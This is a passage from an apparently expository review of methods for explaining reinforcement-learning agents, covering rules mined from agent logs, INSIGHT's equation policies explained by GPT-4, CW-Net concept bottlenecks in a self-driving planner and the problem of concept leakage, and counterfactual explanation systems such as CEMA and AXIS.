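In the MountainCar results, the reward the rules earned was also only loosely related to how well they matched the agent's actions. Increasing the number of levels from two to five raised the average recall, the share of each action's instances that the rules found, from 63 to 92 per cent, but the reward hardly changed, from −69.7 to −68.8. The two-level rules must have missed many instances of at least one action, and this could not be seen from their reward. Increasing the levels from five to seven lowered the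 F1 score only from 87 to 85, yet the reward fell to −87.5.

In the telecom case, better agreement actually went with worse performance:

| Controller | Agent's actions matched | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from APE, two levels | 72.0% | 0.527 |
| Frequency-based rules, two levels | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| Frequency-based rules, six levels | 78.9% | 0.497 |
| Frequency-based rules, six levels, adjusted for F1 | 80.2% | 0.505 |
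| Neural-network agent | – | 0.554 |

The rules that matched the agent least came closest to its reward, but they scored higher than the agent for signal strength and therefore lower for quality. An operator who wants a readable controller might reasonably choose them. The rules in the fourth row are better for explaining why the existing agent tilts the antennas, although even those differ from the agent on one action in five. The paper doesn't report how a controller that never moved the antennas would score, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.544 is due to the rules.

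All these figures probably make the rules look somewhat better than they are. Terra and colleagues measured agreement on the same recordings that produced the rules. The test episodes in the games used random seeds 0 to 9, and the recordings also used seeds counting up from 0, so the tests probably started from positions already in the data that produced the rules. For the three games, the paper doesn't give the original agent's score for comparison.

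### Success without the agent's reasons

Running the rules is still a better test than asking people whether a sentence sounds right, because the rules can fail. In Cart-Pole, the pole fell when the rules controlled the cart but not when the agent did, so the sentences the rules are based on must leave out something the agent depends on.

Success is harder to interpret, and a formula that Garrido-Merchán uses makes the reason exact. Let $\pi$ be an agent that always takes its preferred action, $\hat\pi$ the rules and $J$ the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Then

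$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\,\big[Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(s,\hat\pi(s))\big].$$

Here $d(s)$ is how often the agent visits state $s$, with early visits counting for more, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following the rules. The bracket is zero where the agent and the rules agree, and also where they disagree but both actions are equally good, so any number of such disagreements leaves the reward unchanged. A single disagreement in a state where one action is disastrous can lower the reward a lot, which fits what happened in Cart-Pole.

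Rules can even perform well because they differ from the agent's behavior. Garrido-Merchán extracts rules from a trained network as a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, then edits them, keeping an edit only if it raises the reward. In a small task with a key and a door, he compared the edited program with agents whose training he had cut short, and the program earned more than the agent in all 15 runs. This is a good way to get a better controller, but every edit that corrects one of the agent's mistakes makes the program a worse description of the agent.

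A copy of the warehouse robot that stops for people instead of pallets would also do well when run, because people and pallets usually appear together. It would stop in nearly all the same places and deliver the same boxes.

### Does the check reach the words?

The reverse step is a limited test of the wording because Terra and colleagues' program builds the rules from the same stored conditions and thresholds that the template used, not from the English sentence. If the template printed "far" instead of "near" by mistake, every score would stay the same.

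A subtler version of this can happen without any mistake. Terra and colleagues describe an expert who considers a signal-to-interference ratio high above 13 decibels, while the data separate better at 10. If the program moves the threshold to 10, the rule may fit the agent better, but the expert will misread "high" in the sentence. The adjustments that raised the F1 scores work by moving thresholds like this. The system also lets experts set the thresholds themselves, which keeps the words familiar but may reduce accuracy.

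To test the wording, researchers could show only the sentence to a person or language model that has not seen the stored condition, and ask which recorded frames it describes. The researchers could then compare those frames with the ones that satisfy the rule. The comparison would reveal a mismatch if, for example, the reader takes "near" to mean within three metres but the rule uses ten. Including the distance in the sentence would fix this with less work.

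Precision also makes explanations longer. Going from two levels to six raised the average number of conditions from about 15 to 21, more than most people could keep in mind, and rewriting them for a lay reader is a separate task. The change also reduced contradictions, such as a robot reporting that it both stops and drives on when a person is near. The average number of conditions listed under more than one action fell from 2.9 to 0.6.

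### Rules about objects

Rule extraction has been a small part of the field. Of the 34 works Saulières lists that imitate a policy with a readable model, 17 use decision trees and only two use rules. Newer work has started to look for rules about named objects.

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, come closest to mining rules from detections. They use 830 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public dataset in which every pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle is labelled. They describe each frame with eleven predicates, which give facts such as "pedestrian nearby: yes" and "crosswalk nearby: yes". They then build a *policy graph*, in which each node is one of these descriptions and the links show how often each action led from one node to another. The technique needs only observed states and actions.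 It comes from *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which extends Hayes and Shah's approach.

To find reasons for the car's actions, the researchers write down "desires" in advance. The desire to let a pedestrian cross, for instance, consists of a situation (the car is moving, with a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead) and the actions that fulfil it (braking or stopping). From any node, the program adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end with the desire fulfilled. If the total is at least 0.5, it attributes to the car the intention to fulfil that desire.

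For 1 per cent of the time, the program attributed to the car an intention to let a pedestrian cross, and the car fulfilled it in 83.6 per cent of those cases. The method selects states where the graph gives at least an even chance of fulfilment, so by the graph's own probabilities the figure can't fall below 50 per cent. The figure also measures only co-occurrence, and the purpose, letting someone cross, comes from the researchers' list.

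An incomplete list of desires can lead to a poor explanation. In one scene, another car cut in without signalling, and the recorded car braked. The program's explanation for braking there was that it furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20 per cent chance of strengthening that intention by 0.008. The program could not give the obvious reason, avoiding a collision, because that was not on the list. Montese and colleagues recognise this and plan to extend the list. An increase as small as 0.008 is at least a warning that the explanation is poor, though a fluent sentence written from the program's output might leave the number out.

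The predicates also limit the answers. One predicate, "objects nearby", covers moving cars, debris, traffic cones and rubbish bins, so no rule can distinguish a lorry from a cone. The nuScenes maps don't record the colour of traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues treated every light as red. They suggest that green lights account for most of the 16.4 per cent of cases in which the car failed to slow down.

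In *FLoRA*, Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025) learn rules from recorded driving for a different purpose, to choose among the routes that a planning program proposes. Starting from 63 predicates about traffic and 20 about the car's plan, their system learned 124 rules. One requires a car above the speed limit to be overtaking at some point. In simulated traffic, the learned rules scored slightly higher than expert-written rules, 0.92 against 0.90 when other cars followed recorded paths and 0.93 against 0.91 when they reacted.

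The records contained only good driving, so a rule that accepted everything would fit them perfectly. Without a constraint to make the rules stricter, every rule the system learned in one test was trivial, such as "true implies true". The rules also depended on the mix of situations in the records. In scenes where cars seldom overtook, the exception for overtaking could disappear and leave a plain speed limit. The finished rules describe acceptable driving and can explain why the system rejected a route, but not why the planner proposed it.

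In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) search for logical rules that account for an agent's recorded behaviour, again using predicates that people define. They measure how often the rules agree with the agent separately for each action, so a user can see if the rules describe one action well, such as stopping, but another badly, such as turning. An overall average would hide this difference. They also measure how much two sets of rules differ in meaning, which can reveal that an agent has changed its strategy during training even though its reward has stayed the same.

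Rules about relations between objects can be short and still apply widely. Garrido-Merchán extracted nine rules about the key, the door and the goal from an agent that had to fetch a key and open a door on an 8 × 8 grid. The same rules worked almost as well on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids, while decision trees that used grid coordinates did well on the original size but scored zero on the others. On tasks without objects to relate, such as Cart-Pole, his rules earned less than decision trees in every run.

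Few studies seem to mine rules from a detector's raw output. Montese and colleagues use labels from the dataset's annotators, Xiong and colleagues assume that the other cars' paths over the next four seconds are known, and Terra and colleagues leave images for future work.

The 1,000-frame example illustrates how a detector's errors would affect these figures. If the detector misses one pedestrian in ten at random, it finds 162 of the 180, and the robot is stopped in 135 of those frames. The share of stops covered falls from 75 to 68 per cent, while the share of pedestrian frames that are stops stays at 83 per cent. If the detector also reports a pedestrian in 40 frames where there is none and the robot is moving, the share of reported pedestrian frames that are stops falls to 67 per cent.

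Errors that depend on the robot's own motion are worse, because they can make a rule look stronger. Suppose the detector makes no false reports but works better on sharp images, so it finds 144 of the 150 pedestrians when the robot is standing still and only 18 of the 30 when it is moving. Then 144 of 162 detections, or 89 per cent, coincide with a stop. Perfect detection would give 83 per cent, so motion blur makes the rule look six points more reliable.

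## Can an agent be built to decide through objects and concepts that have names?

A rule mined from a robot's log describes what the robot tends to do, but not necessarily why. Engineers can try to address this by building an agent that bases its decisions on quantities a person can name, such as the height of a ball or the presence of a stopped vehicle. An explanation can then use the same numbers that the agent used. The INSIGHT system does this with object positions in video games, and CW-Net does it with concepts like "close to cyclist" in a self-driving car.

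### From pixels to coordinates

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, introduced INSIGHT. "Neuro-symbolic" means that the agent combines neural networks with readable formulas. Before it can use a formula about the ball, it has to find the ball, and the researchers prepare it for this in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary neural agent for 10 million steps and save 10,000 consecutive frames from the last million, when it plays well enough to meet most of the game's objects.
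2. Outline the objects with FastSAM, a model that divides an image into regions, and keep the outlines with a confidence of at least 0.9.
3. Follow each outline from frame to frame with a tracking model, DeAot, and run FastSAM again every ten frames to pick up new objects.
4. Turn each outline into a centre, a width and a height, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Train a small network to predict these numbers from the game's image.

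INSIGHT uses the small network for speed. It needs about 2 milliseconds per decision in Pong, while an agent that used SPACE, an older object-finding model, needed 50. The network receives the last four frames together, so its output includes information about movement. It also predicts which objects are present, and INSIGHT hides the coordinates of absent ones from the policy.

The outlines are accurate in some games, but in others many of them match no known object. Luo and colleagues checked them against a dataset of known object positions. In Pong, FastSAM and DeAot found 98.7 per cent of the objects, and 96.3 per cent of their outlines matched an object in the dataset. In Ms Pac-Man, they found 97.8 per cent of the objects, but only 30.5 per cent of their outlines matched one.

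FastSAM and DeAot produce outlines without labels, so at this stage the ball is just a numbered object. The researchers connect that number with the word "ball" only when they write the prompt for the language model.

### A policy written as equations

The policy is a set of equations that turn coordinates into a score for each action. Luo and colleagues use an *equation learner*, a network whose units compute simple functions such as squares, cubes, sums and products. A penalty during training pushes most of the coefficients to zero, and the researchers can write out the remaining terms as ordinary formulas.

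An agent restricted to such formulas explores a game badly, so INSIGHT trains two policies at once. A neural policy plays the game and learns from the rewards. It uses the perception network's internal features, which hold more information than the coordinates. The equation policy $\pi_{\text{eq}}$ learns to copy it by minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_{\text{neural}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{eq}}(a|s)\big],$$

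which is small when the equations give high probability to the neural policy's actions.

Zhang and colleagues' decision trees also copied another policy, but the original policy still chose the actions and the trees only explained it. INSIGHT instead uses its copy, a set of equations, to choose the actions. A disagreement between the two policies may lower the score, but it doesn't make the explanation false, because the explanation describes the equations that chose the action.

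Readable policies have often played games badly. The table compares INSIGHT's average scores with those of a neural agent of the same design, the best of four earlier symbolic methods in each game, and a human player.

| Game | INSIGHT | Neural agent | Best earlier symbolic method | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| BeamRider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,342 | 5,775 |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 41 | 310 |
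| Qbert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 770 | 13,455 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 1,001 | 1,652 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 724 | 20,182 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 13 | 32 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,937 | 15,693 |

INSIGHT had a higher average score than the neural agent in seven of the nine games and came close in the other two. Each average covers only three training runs, and some of those runs differed widely. In Enduro, the neural agent averaged 677 with a standard deviation of 730. The results therefore show that equations needn't play much worse than a neural network, but not that they play better. INSIGHT's lead over earlier symbolic methods is large in most games, though some of those methods were at a disadvantage. DSP, for example, can't process images, so Luo and colleagues gave it coordinates from INSIGHT's perception network.

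After 5 million steps in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, INSIGHT completed 63 per cent of its drives, compared with 49 per cent for the neural agent.

### Telling GPT-4 what the variables mean

A policy made of equations is open to inspection, but most people would get little out of inspecting it. The Pong policy that Luo and colleagues print has six equations, two for each of the actions "up", "down" and "no move". One of them has more than 20 terms. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the scores for "up", $d_1$ and $d_2$ those for "down", and $n_1$ and $n_2$ those for "no move", the probability of moving up is

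$$P(\text{up})=\frac{e^{u_1}+e^{u_2}}{e^{u_1}+e^{u_2}+e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+e^{n_1}+e^{n_2}}.$$

When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the equations, it replied with remarks that would apply to almost any policy, such as "the policy is complex, involving non-linear combinations of input variables". To get more useful explanations, they added a step they call *concept grounding*, which connects each symbol with a thing in the game.

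The prompt for Pong first describes the rules and the three actions. It then explains the coordinate system, in which the origin is the top left corner and y increases downwards. Each variable's name gives the axis, the object and the frame, so `y_ball_4` is the ball's vertical position in the current frame and `y_ball_3` is its vertical position one step earlier. GPT-4 can compare the two to work out whether the ball is moving up or down.

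The prompt also tells GPT-4 to work out first how each variable affects an action's scores, then how the scores affect the probabilities, and only then to write a summary. GPT-4 may use background knowledge of Pong, but it must base its conclusions on the mathematics. Luo and colleagues say that in preliminary tests these rules brought the explanations closer to what the policy did, though they give no figures.

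The result was partly right. GPT-4 correctly identified the opponent's paddle as influential and left out the ball, whose coefficients were small. It also wrote that the agent was less likely to move up when its paddle was already moving up. That followed from one part of the formula, but GPT-4 had not worked out the overall effect, which another part made hard to determine.

The names make the text readable, but they also bring in what the language model has learned about Pong. The name `y_ball_4` will lead the model to treat the ball as important. In the printed equations, no term containing the ball has a coefficient above 0.15, while one coefficient for the opponent's paddle is 2.8 and one for the agent's own paddle is 8.2. Delfosse and colleagues had to hide the opponent to discover that their Pong agents were following its paddle. Here, the equations give readers good reason to suspect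 the same behavior before running a test. INSIGHT averaged 20.9 points out of a possible 21, so such a problem would not be visible in its score.

### The gradients behind one move

To explain a single move, GPT-4 also receives the value of every variable at that moment and a *gradient* for each. The gradient measures how sensitive the chosen action is to a small change in the variable:

$$g_j=\frac{\partial \log \pi(a|x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

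If the variable $x_j$ increases by a small amount $\delta$, the action's probability is multiplied by roughly $e^{g_j\delta}$. A positive gradient means that increasing the variable makes the action more likely. These are some of the 16 coordinates in a prompt that asks why the agent moved up:

| Variable | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position, current frame | 1.00 | 0.0013 |
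| Ball, height, current frame | 0.73 | 0.0007 |
| Opponent's paddle, height, three steps ago | 1.00 | 0.0209 |
| Opponent's paddle, height, two steps ago | 1.00 | 0.0167 |
| Agent's paddle, height, one step ago | 1.00 | 0.0458 |
| Agent's paddle, height, current frame | 0.00 | −0.0494 |

The largest gradient for the opponent's paddle is about 16 times the largest for the ball. In GPT-4's explanation, the decision was more sensitive to the opponent than to the ball, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the agent was exploiting the opponent's fixed behaviour. A rationalisation would almost certainly have been that the agent's paddle moved up to meet the ball.

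However, gradients can badly underestimate the effect of a large change. With these values, the equations give "up" a probability above 99 per cent, so small changes hardly affect it and every gradient is tiny. If the agent's paddle had been at the bottom of the screen in the current frame, with a height of 1 instead of 0, extending the gradient in a straight line would predict a fall of about 5 per cent in the probability of "up", but the equations give a far larger fall. It would be safer to put the changed value into the equations and report the new probability, which takes a computer almost no time.

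The table also mistakenly puts the agent's paddle at the very bottom of the screen in one frame and at the very top in the next, which isn't possible in Pong. Luo and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 had misjudged the paddle's movement, and they suggest unstable coordinate predictions as the cause. But the equations used those same wrong coordinates to choose the agent's action. "The agent moved up because its paddle had jumped to the top of the screen" could therefore be a faithful explanation of the action even though it describes the game incorrectly.

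Luo and colleagues present these texts as examples and leave quantitative evaluation to future work, so the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4's explanations are right. The equations would make this fairly easy to test. If GPT-4 writes that a lower ball makes "down" more likely, a program can lower the ball in a few thousand recorded states and count how often "down" becomes more likely. Newer language models should make fewer algebra errors, but the check would still be worth running because it tests the explanation against the policy itself.

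### Concepts inside a driving planner

Coordinates are enough to explain an action in Pong, but a passenger who asks why the car stopped suddenly doesn't want the coordinates of 30 vehicles. A *concept bottleneck model* works at a higher level, first predicting a set of named concepts from its input and then making its decision from those predictions.

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a real car. The team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Motional, a company that develops self-driving taxis. *Nature* published the final version in September 2026. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, goes inside a working planner. The planner is the part of the car's software that receives a summary of the surroundings and chooses a *trajectory*, the path and speed for the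 next few seconds.

CW-Net puts a concept classifier and a new reward layer in place of the planner's last stage. Leaving aside how the planner represents each possible trajectory, the calculation is

$$z=f(x),\qquad \hat c=g(z),\qquad r=h(\hat c).$$

Here $x$ is the scene and $f$ is the existing planner up to its last stage, with internal features $z$ as its output. The classifier $g$ turns these features into a score for each concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The new layer $h$ turns the concept scores into rewards for trajectories, and the planner prefers the trajectory with the highest reward.

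The original network $f$ stays frozen, and training changes only $g$ and $h$ to make the concept scores match the labels attached to each scene and the resulting choices match the original planner's. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million examples, each with several labelled concepts.

CW-Net reduced driving quality only slightly. Momchil Tomov, a Motional researcher who worked on it, says in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the difference from leading driving algorithms is less than 1 per cent (Tomov, 2026). That figure is an average over many situations. As with the rules for phone masts, two controllers can earn similar scores while making different choices, so CW-Net could drive as well as the original planner and still brake at different moments. Its explanations apply to the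 car with CW-Net installed. Using them to explain the original planner would require comparing the two systems decision by decision.

### A phantom vehicle and an ignored cyclist

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on a Motional car with a safety driver at the wheel. The planner was an earlier, experimental version, and its known gaps led to behavior that CW-Net could explain. Three of the situations involved parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist.

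In the cone test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped again. CW-Net's display listed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle there. Tomov attributes this to the planner's training data, which had led the planner to "hallucinate" a vehicle at that spot.

Removing the cone was a proper counterfactual test on a real road, and it showed that the car would stop without the cone. But something other than the phantom vehicle might have caused the stop. Engineers could test the phantom vehicle's role directly by lowering the score for "approaching stopped vehicle", leaving the other scores unchanged, and checking whether the planner still stops the car. CW-Net's design makes this possible because engineers can overwrite the score.

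The display showed a vehicle that wasn't there, but if the score did make the planner stop, it also correctly showed why the car stopped, which was more useful for the driver to know. Concept accuracy is therefore a confusing measure for systems like CW-Net. Researchers calculate it by comparing the concept scores with labels of the scene, so they would count the phantom vehicle as an error. Some of those errors will come from the classifier misclassifying the planner's features, and others from the planner misinterpreting the scene. Neither an accuracy percentage nor the display shows which kind of error occurred. With no cone or vehicle in sight, the driver could at least tell that something was wrong. On a busy street, a false "approaching stopped vehicle" would be much harder to notice.

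In the cyclist test, the car reliably stopped as it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the planner had responded to the cyclist, but CW-Net's output indicated that it had not. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision, and that the car stopped only because its emergency braking activated when it got too close. After learning that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, the driver became more cautious.

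The parked-car test is weaker evidence for CW-Net's central claim because, according to a footnote in Kenny and colleagues' preprint, the concept classifier ran alongside the planner in this test and the concepts did not determine the trajectory. The display could still give the driver some information about the planner's internal features. But the robot-arm experiments by Jiang and colleagues showed that a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does.

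Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people, using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. Those who received CW-Net's explanations predicted the car's behavior significantly better. This is good evidence that the explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful. A concept classifier running alongside the planner might improve people's predictions just as much, because its output would still correlate with braking and turning.

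### What else can a concept score contain?

Eoin Kenny told MIT News that "CW-Net is causally faithful in how it makes decisions." Tomov likewise writes that the car's final decision-making system acts only on the concepts. In the layout where the reward layer receives only the concept scores, the scores do cause the choice. It is less certain that the named concepts do, because a score can contain more information than its name suggests.

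Suppose engineers give the warehouse robot a concept layer with a single concept, "pallet ahead". The robot still passes pallets on the left when there is a sign on the left wall and on the right when there isn't, but nobody put the sign on the list of concepts. Training could produce these scores:

| Scene | Label for "pallet ahead" | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | No | 0.03 | Drive on |
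| Pallet, no sign | Yes | 0.98 | Slow, pass on the right |
| Pallet and sign | Yes | 0.90 | Slow, pass on the left |

The "pallet ahead" concept is always right if any score above 0.5 counts as "yes". But the next layer has learned to steer left when the score is near 0.90 and right when it is near 0.98, so the score also carries information about the sign. The display would read "pallet ahead" in both cases, and a language model would write that the robot passed on the left because of the pallet. That explanation would omit the sign, which caused the robot to go left, even though every number in the decision went through a named concept.

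A model that decides through named concepts can store other information in their scores, which researchers call *leakage*. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that a pathologist can see in a tissue sample, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. The model may learn to store signs of spread in the score for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that score would also change the hidden information, and could make the recommendation worse.

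Training encourages leakage when the concepts and the task share a single objective. A jointly trained model minimises

$$\lambda L_{\text{concept}}+L_{\text{task}},$$

where $L_{\text{concept}}$ is the error in the concepts, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error in the final decision, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. If a small distortion in a concept score improves the decision, the total error falls. Parisini and colleagues demonstrated this with two yes-or-no concepts and a task whose answer is "yes" if either concept is true. With $\lambda=1$, the scores for one concept already varied with the value of the other. With $\lambda=0.01$, they looked more like the answer to the task than like the concept they were named after.

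Parisini and colleagues list incomplete sets of concepts and scores that can hold too much detail among the main causes of leakage. Both may affect CW-Net. Its preprint describes joint training, with the concept scores passed on as *logits*, unrounded numbers that can take any value. A short list of driving concepts is also unlikely to be complete. For example, "approaching stopped vehicle" is true at 10 metres and at 40, but a planner needs to brake much harder at 10. If CW-Net drives almost as well as planners without a concept layer, its scores probably carry information about distance, speed or position that their names don't convey.

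This may be harmless for distance to a stopped vehicle, since an explanation that omits the number of metres is incomplete but not misleading. The explanation would be misleading if the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" also rose for wet roads or for a particular junction, because the display would show the same label either way.

The display can add to the confusion. If it showed a score of 0.87 for "close to cyclist", most people would think the system was 87 per cent sure. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that leakage rules out this interpretation, because the score also encodes information other than the chance that the concept is present.

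### Tests and remedies for leakage

Leakage can be present even when an agent drives well and predicts its concepts accurately. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect a model's performance. The paper therefore compares how well a simple classifier predicts the final answer when given the true concept labels and when given the model's predicted scores instead. If the classifier does better with the predicted scores, they must contain information that the labels don't.

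*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a harsher test. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a frog might carry the labels of a lorry, and trained the models again. A model that decides through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 10 per cent accuracy when there are ten categories. Two of the designs stayed at or near that level, but another, LF-CBM, remained almost as accurate as before.

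The same test would suit CW-Net. The engineers could shuffle the labels among the driving scenes, retrain the concept classifier and the reward layer, and see how well the car drives in simulation. If it still drove well with "close to cyclist" attached to random scenes, that would show the reward layer can do without the meaning of the words. If it drove badly, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a model can rely on the meaning of its concepts and also use leaked information.

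Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. It requires the part of the network assigned to a concept to contain all the information about that concept, but it doesn't forbid anything else. In the worst case, that part could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. If $Z_j$ is the network's representation of concept $C_j$ and $X$ is the input, the missing requirement is

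$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)=0.$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another. The equation means that once the concept's value is known, the representation gives no further information about the scene. The equation does not hold in the warehouse example, because among scenes with a pallet, the score still indicates whether there is a sign.

To approximate this requirement, Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each representation towards a fixed value. For a yes-or-no concept, that value is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. In the warehouse example, the penalty would pull the scores for the two pallet scenes together, so the robot could no longer use the difference to choose a side.

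This also affects tests that check an explanation by overwriting a score, commonly with a typical low or high value from the training data, such as the 5th or 95th percentile. If the score also holds other information, overwriting it changes that information too. In the cone test, lowering "approaching stopped vehicle" might make the car drive on, but if the score also contained information about the junction, you couldn't tell from the result which change made the car drive on.

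A cruder remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the next layer receives it. For a planner, though, rounding would discard the difference between a vehicle at 10 metres and one at 40, unless the engineers added concepts for distance. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) observes that some models send extra information around their concepts, known as leakage, and that restricting such a model to the concepts alone can make it much worse at its task. If a car brakes too late as a result, a perfect explanation does not make up for it. It is probably better to add concepts until leakage no longer helps much, though this lengthens the list on the display.

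INSIGHT's coordinates could leak too, since its perception network keeps changing while the equations learn to copy the neural policy. Training includes a penalty for wrong positions, which seems to work in most games. Luo and colleagues compared INSIGHT with a version whose perception network stayed fixed. INSIGHT located the objects its equations used more accurately in eight of the nine games. In the ninth, Breakout, its average error for those objects was 5.4 per cent of the screen, against 2.5 per cent for the fixed version. Its average error for all objects was also higher, at 7.3 per cent against 4.5 per cent.

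The coordinates in Breakout may simply have drifted, or they may have moved because the equations worked better with the wrong values. Nobody seems to have tested which. In Freeway, the error for relevant objects was 14.8 per cent of the screen even after training. With an error that large, a variable named after a car is at best a loose guide to the car's position, and GPT-4 cannot detect this from the prompt.

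### Which part of the car does the explanation cover?

In the cyclist test, someone watching from the pavement would have said that the car stopped for the cyclist. This was correct in a sense, because the emergency braking activated when the car got too close, but it was false as an explanation of the planner's decision. The published accounts differ slightly about detection. MIT News says that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov says that the vehicle detected the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decisions on this. Both can be true if another part of the vehicle handles detection.

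| Part of the car | What it did in the cyclist test | Does CW-Net explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Detected the cyclist, according to Tomov | No |
| Experimental planner | Chose a trajectory towards a collision | Yes |
| Emergency braking | Stopped the car | No |

CW-Net explains the middle row, so it could show that the planner had not responded to the cyclist. It could not show what had stopped the car, which the researchers learned from follow-up analysis. Tomov's statement that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it" is therefore too strong. It holds when the planner initiates the braking, which it did not do in the cyclist test.

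A low concept score is also harder to interpret than a high one. If the score for "close to cyclist" stays low, the cyclist may have had no effect on the plan, or may have affected it through information that leaked into another score. In this case the planned trajectory headed for a collision, which showed that the cyclist had no effect.

A full answer to "Why did the car stop?" would have been, "The emergency brake stopped the car because it was too close to a cyclist. The planner had not responded to the cyclist." The first sentence has to come from the braking system's log, and the second from the planner. Love and colleagues found that their home robot's answers were most accurate when the system first worked out which module was responsible and consulted only that one. Here the system would need to consult both modules, because the driver has to know that the planner failed before the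 car meets another cyclist. The display should at least show when emergency braking has taken over from the planner. Otherwise, a passenger who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" light up during an emergency stop will reasonably assume that this is why the car is braking.

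## How can a system answer "why not?" and "what if?"

CW-Net's display can show which concepts were active when a car slowed down behind a lorry. It is less useful to a passenger who asks, "Why didn't you overtake?" The car didn't overtake, so neither the display nor the log shows what would have happened if it had.

The question also has two meanings. The passenger may want to know what would have happened if the car had pulled out. A system can answer this by forcing the car to overtake in a simulation and observing the outcome, such as a near miss with an oncoming van. This version concerns $P(\text{outcome}\mid s, do(\text{overtake}))$, where $s$ is the original scene. Or the passenger may want to know why the car didn't choose to overtake. The system then has to find a changed scene $s'$ in which $\pi(s')=\text{overtake}$, for instance by removing the van and running the policy again.

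A simulator still needs the record of what happened, which supplies the starting positions and evidence about chance events. If the van's driver was distracted and would have braked late, a fresh simulation with an attentive driver might end safely and make overtaking look like a better choice than it was. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) addresses this problem for control systems run by a language model. Its method infers from the record which chance events probably occurred, then reruns the changed case with the same ones.

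A complete answer pairs each reason with a change that would have reversed the decision. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) defines an answer to "Why A and not B?" this way. In its example, a carer asks why a robot ended a task instead of repeating a sequence for the user. The reason is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and the counterfactual must give a level at which the robot would have repeated the sequence.

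### A hundred futures for one lane change

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues answered such questions without a language model. Their system, CEMA, explains the decisions of a driving planner called IGP2, which predicts where other vehicles are heading, simulates possible futures and picks the manoeuvres with the best expected reward. In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car from the left and slows down to turn right at a junction, and the self-driving car moves into the left lane.

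CEMA rolls the scene back to before the lane change and simulates 100 futures, in some of which the car changes lanes and in others it doesn't. To find a purpose, it compares the average of each part $r_i$ of the reward, such as travel time or collisions:

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}[r_i\mid\text{lane change}]-\mathbb{E}[r_i\mid\text{no lane change}].$$

CEMA takes the part with the largest difference as the purpose. To find a cause, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles did, and picks the behaviours with the largest weights. When asked "Why aren't you going straight?", it answered that going straight would take longer to reach the goal. When asked why that was slower, it answered that the other vehicle was slowing down.

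These correlations are better evidence than correlations in a log, because the simulator draws the other vehicles' goals and routes at random from its predictions. But CEMA may still be unable to separate behaviours that usually occur together, such as turning right and slowing down beforehand.

In a study with 200 people, participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the best ones other people had written. But the researchers had to translate each question into code by hand, and CEMA could cite only features they had listed in advance.

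### One question, four queries

A language model can read the question and decide which alternatives to try. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, built a system called AXIS on this idea. The language model receives a text description of the vehicles' movements and can send four kinds of query to a simulator based on IGP2:

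- `what` asks what a vehicle was doing at a given time.
- `remove` reruns the scene without one of the vehicles.
- `whatif` makes a vehicle carry out a named manoeuvre from a given time.
- `add` puts in a new vehicle with a starting point and a destination.

After each query, the simulator returns what the vehicles did and, for a new simulation, the reward. The language model then writes a provisional explanation and chooses the next query. It can stop whenever it has enough information, up to a limit of ten rounds. On average, it took about five.

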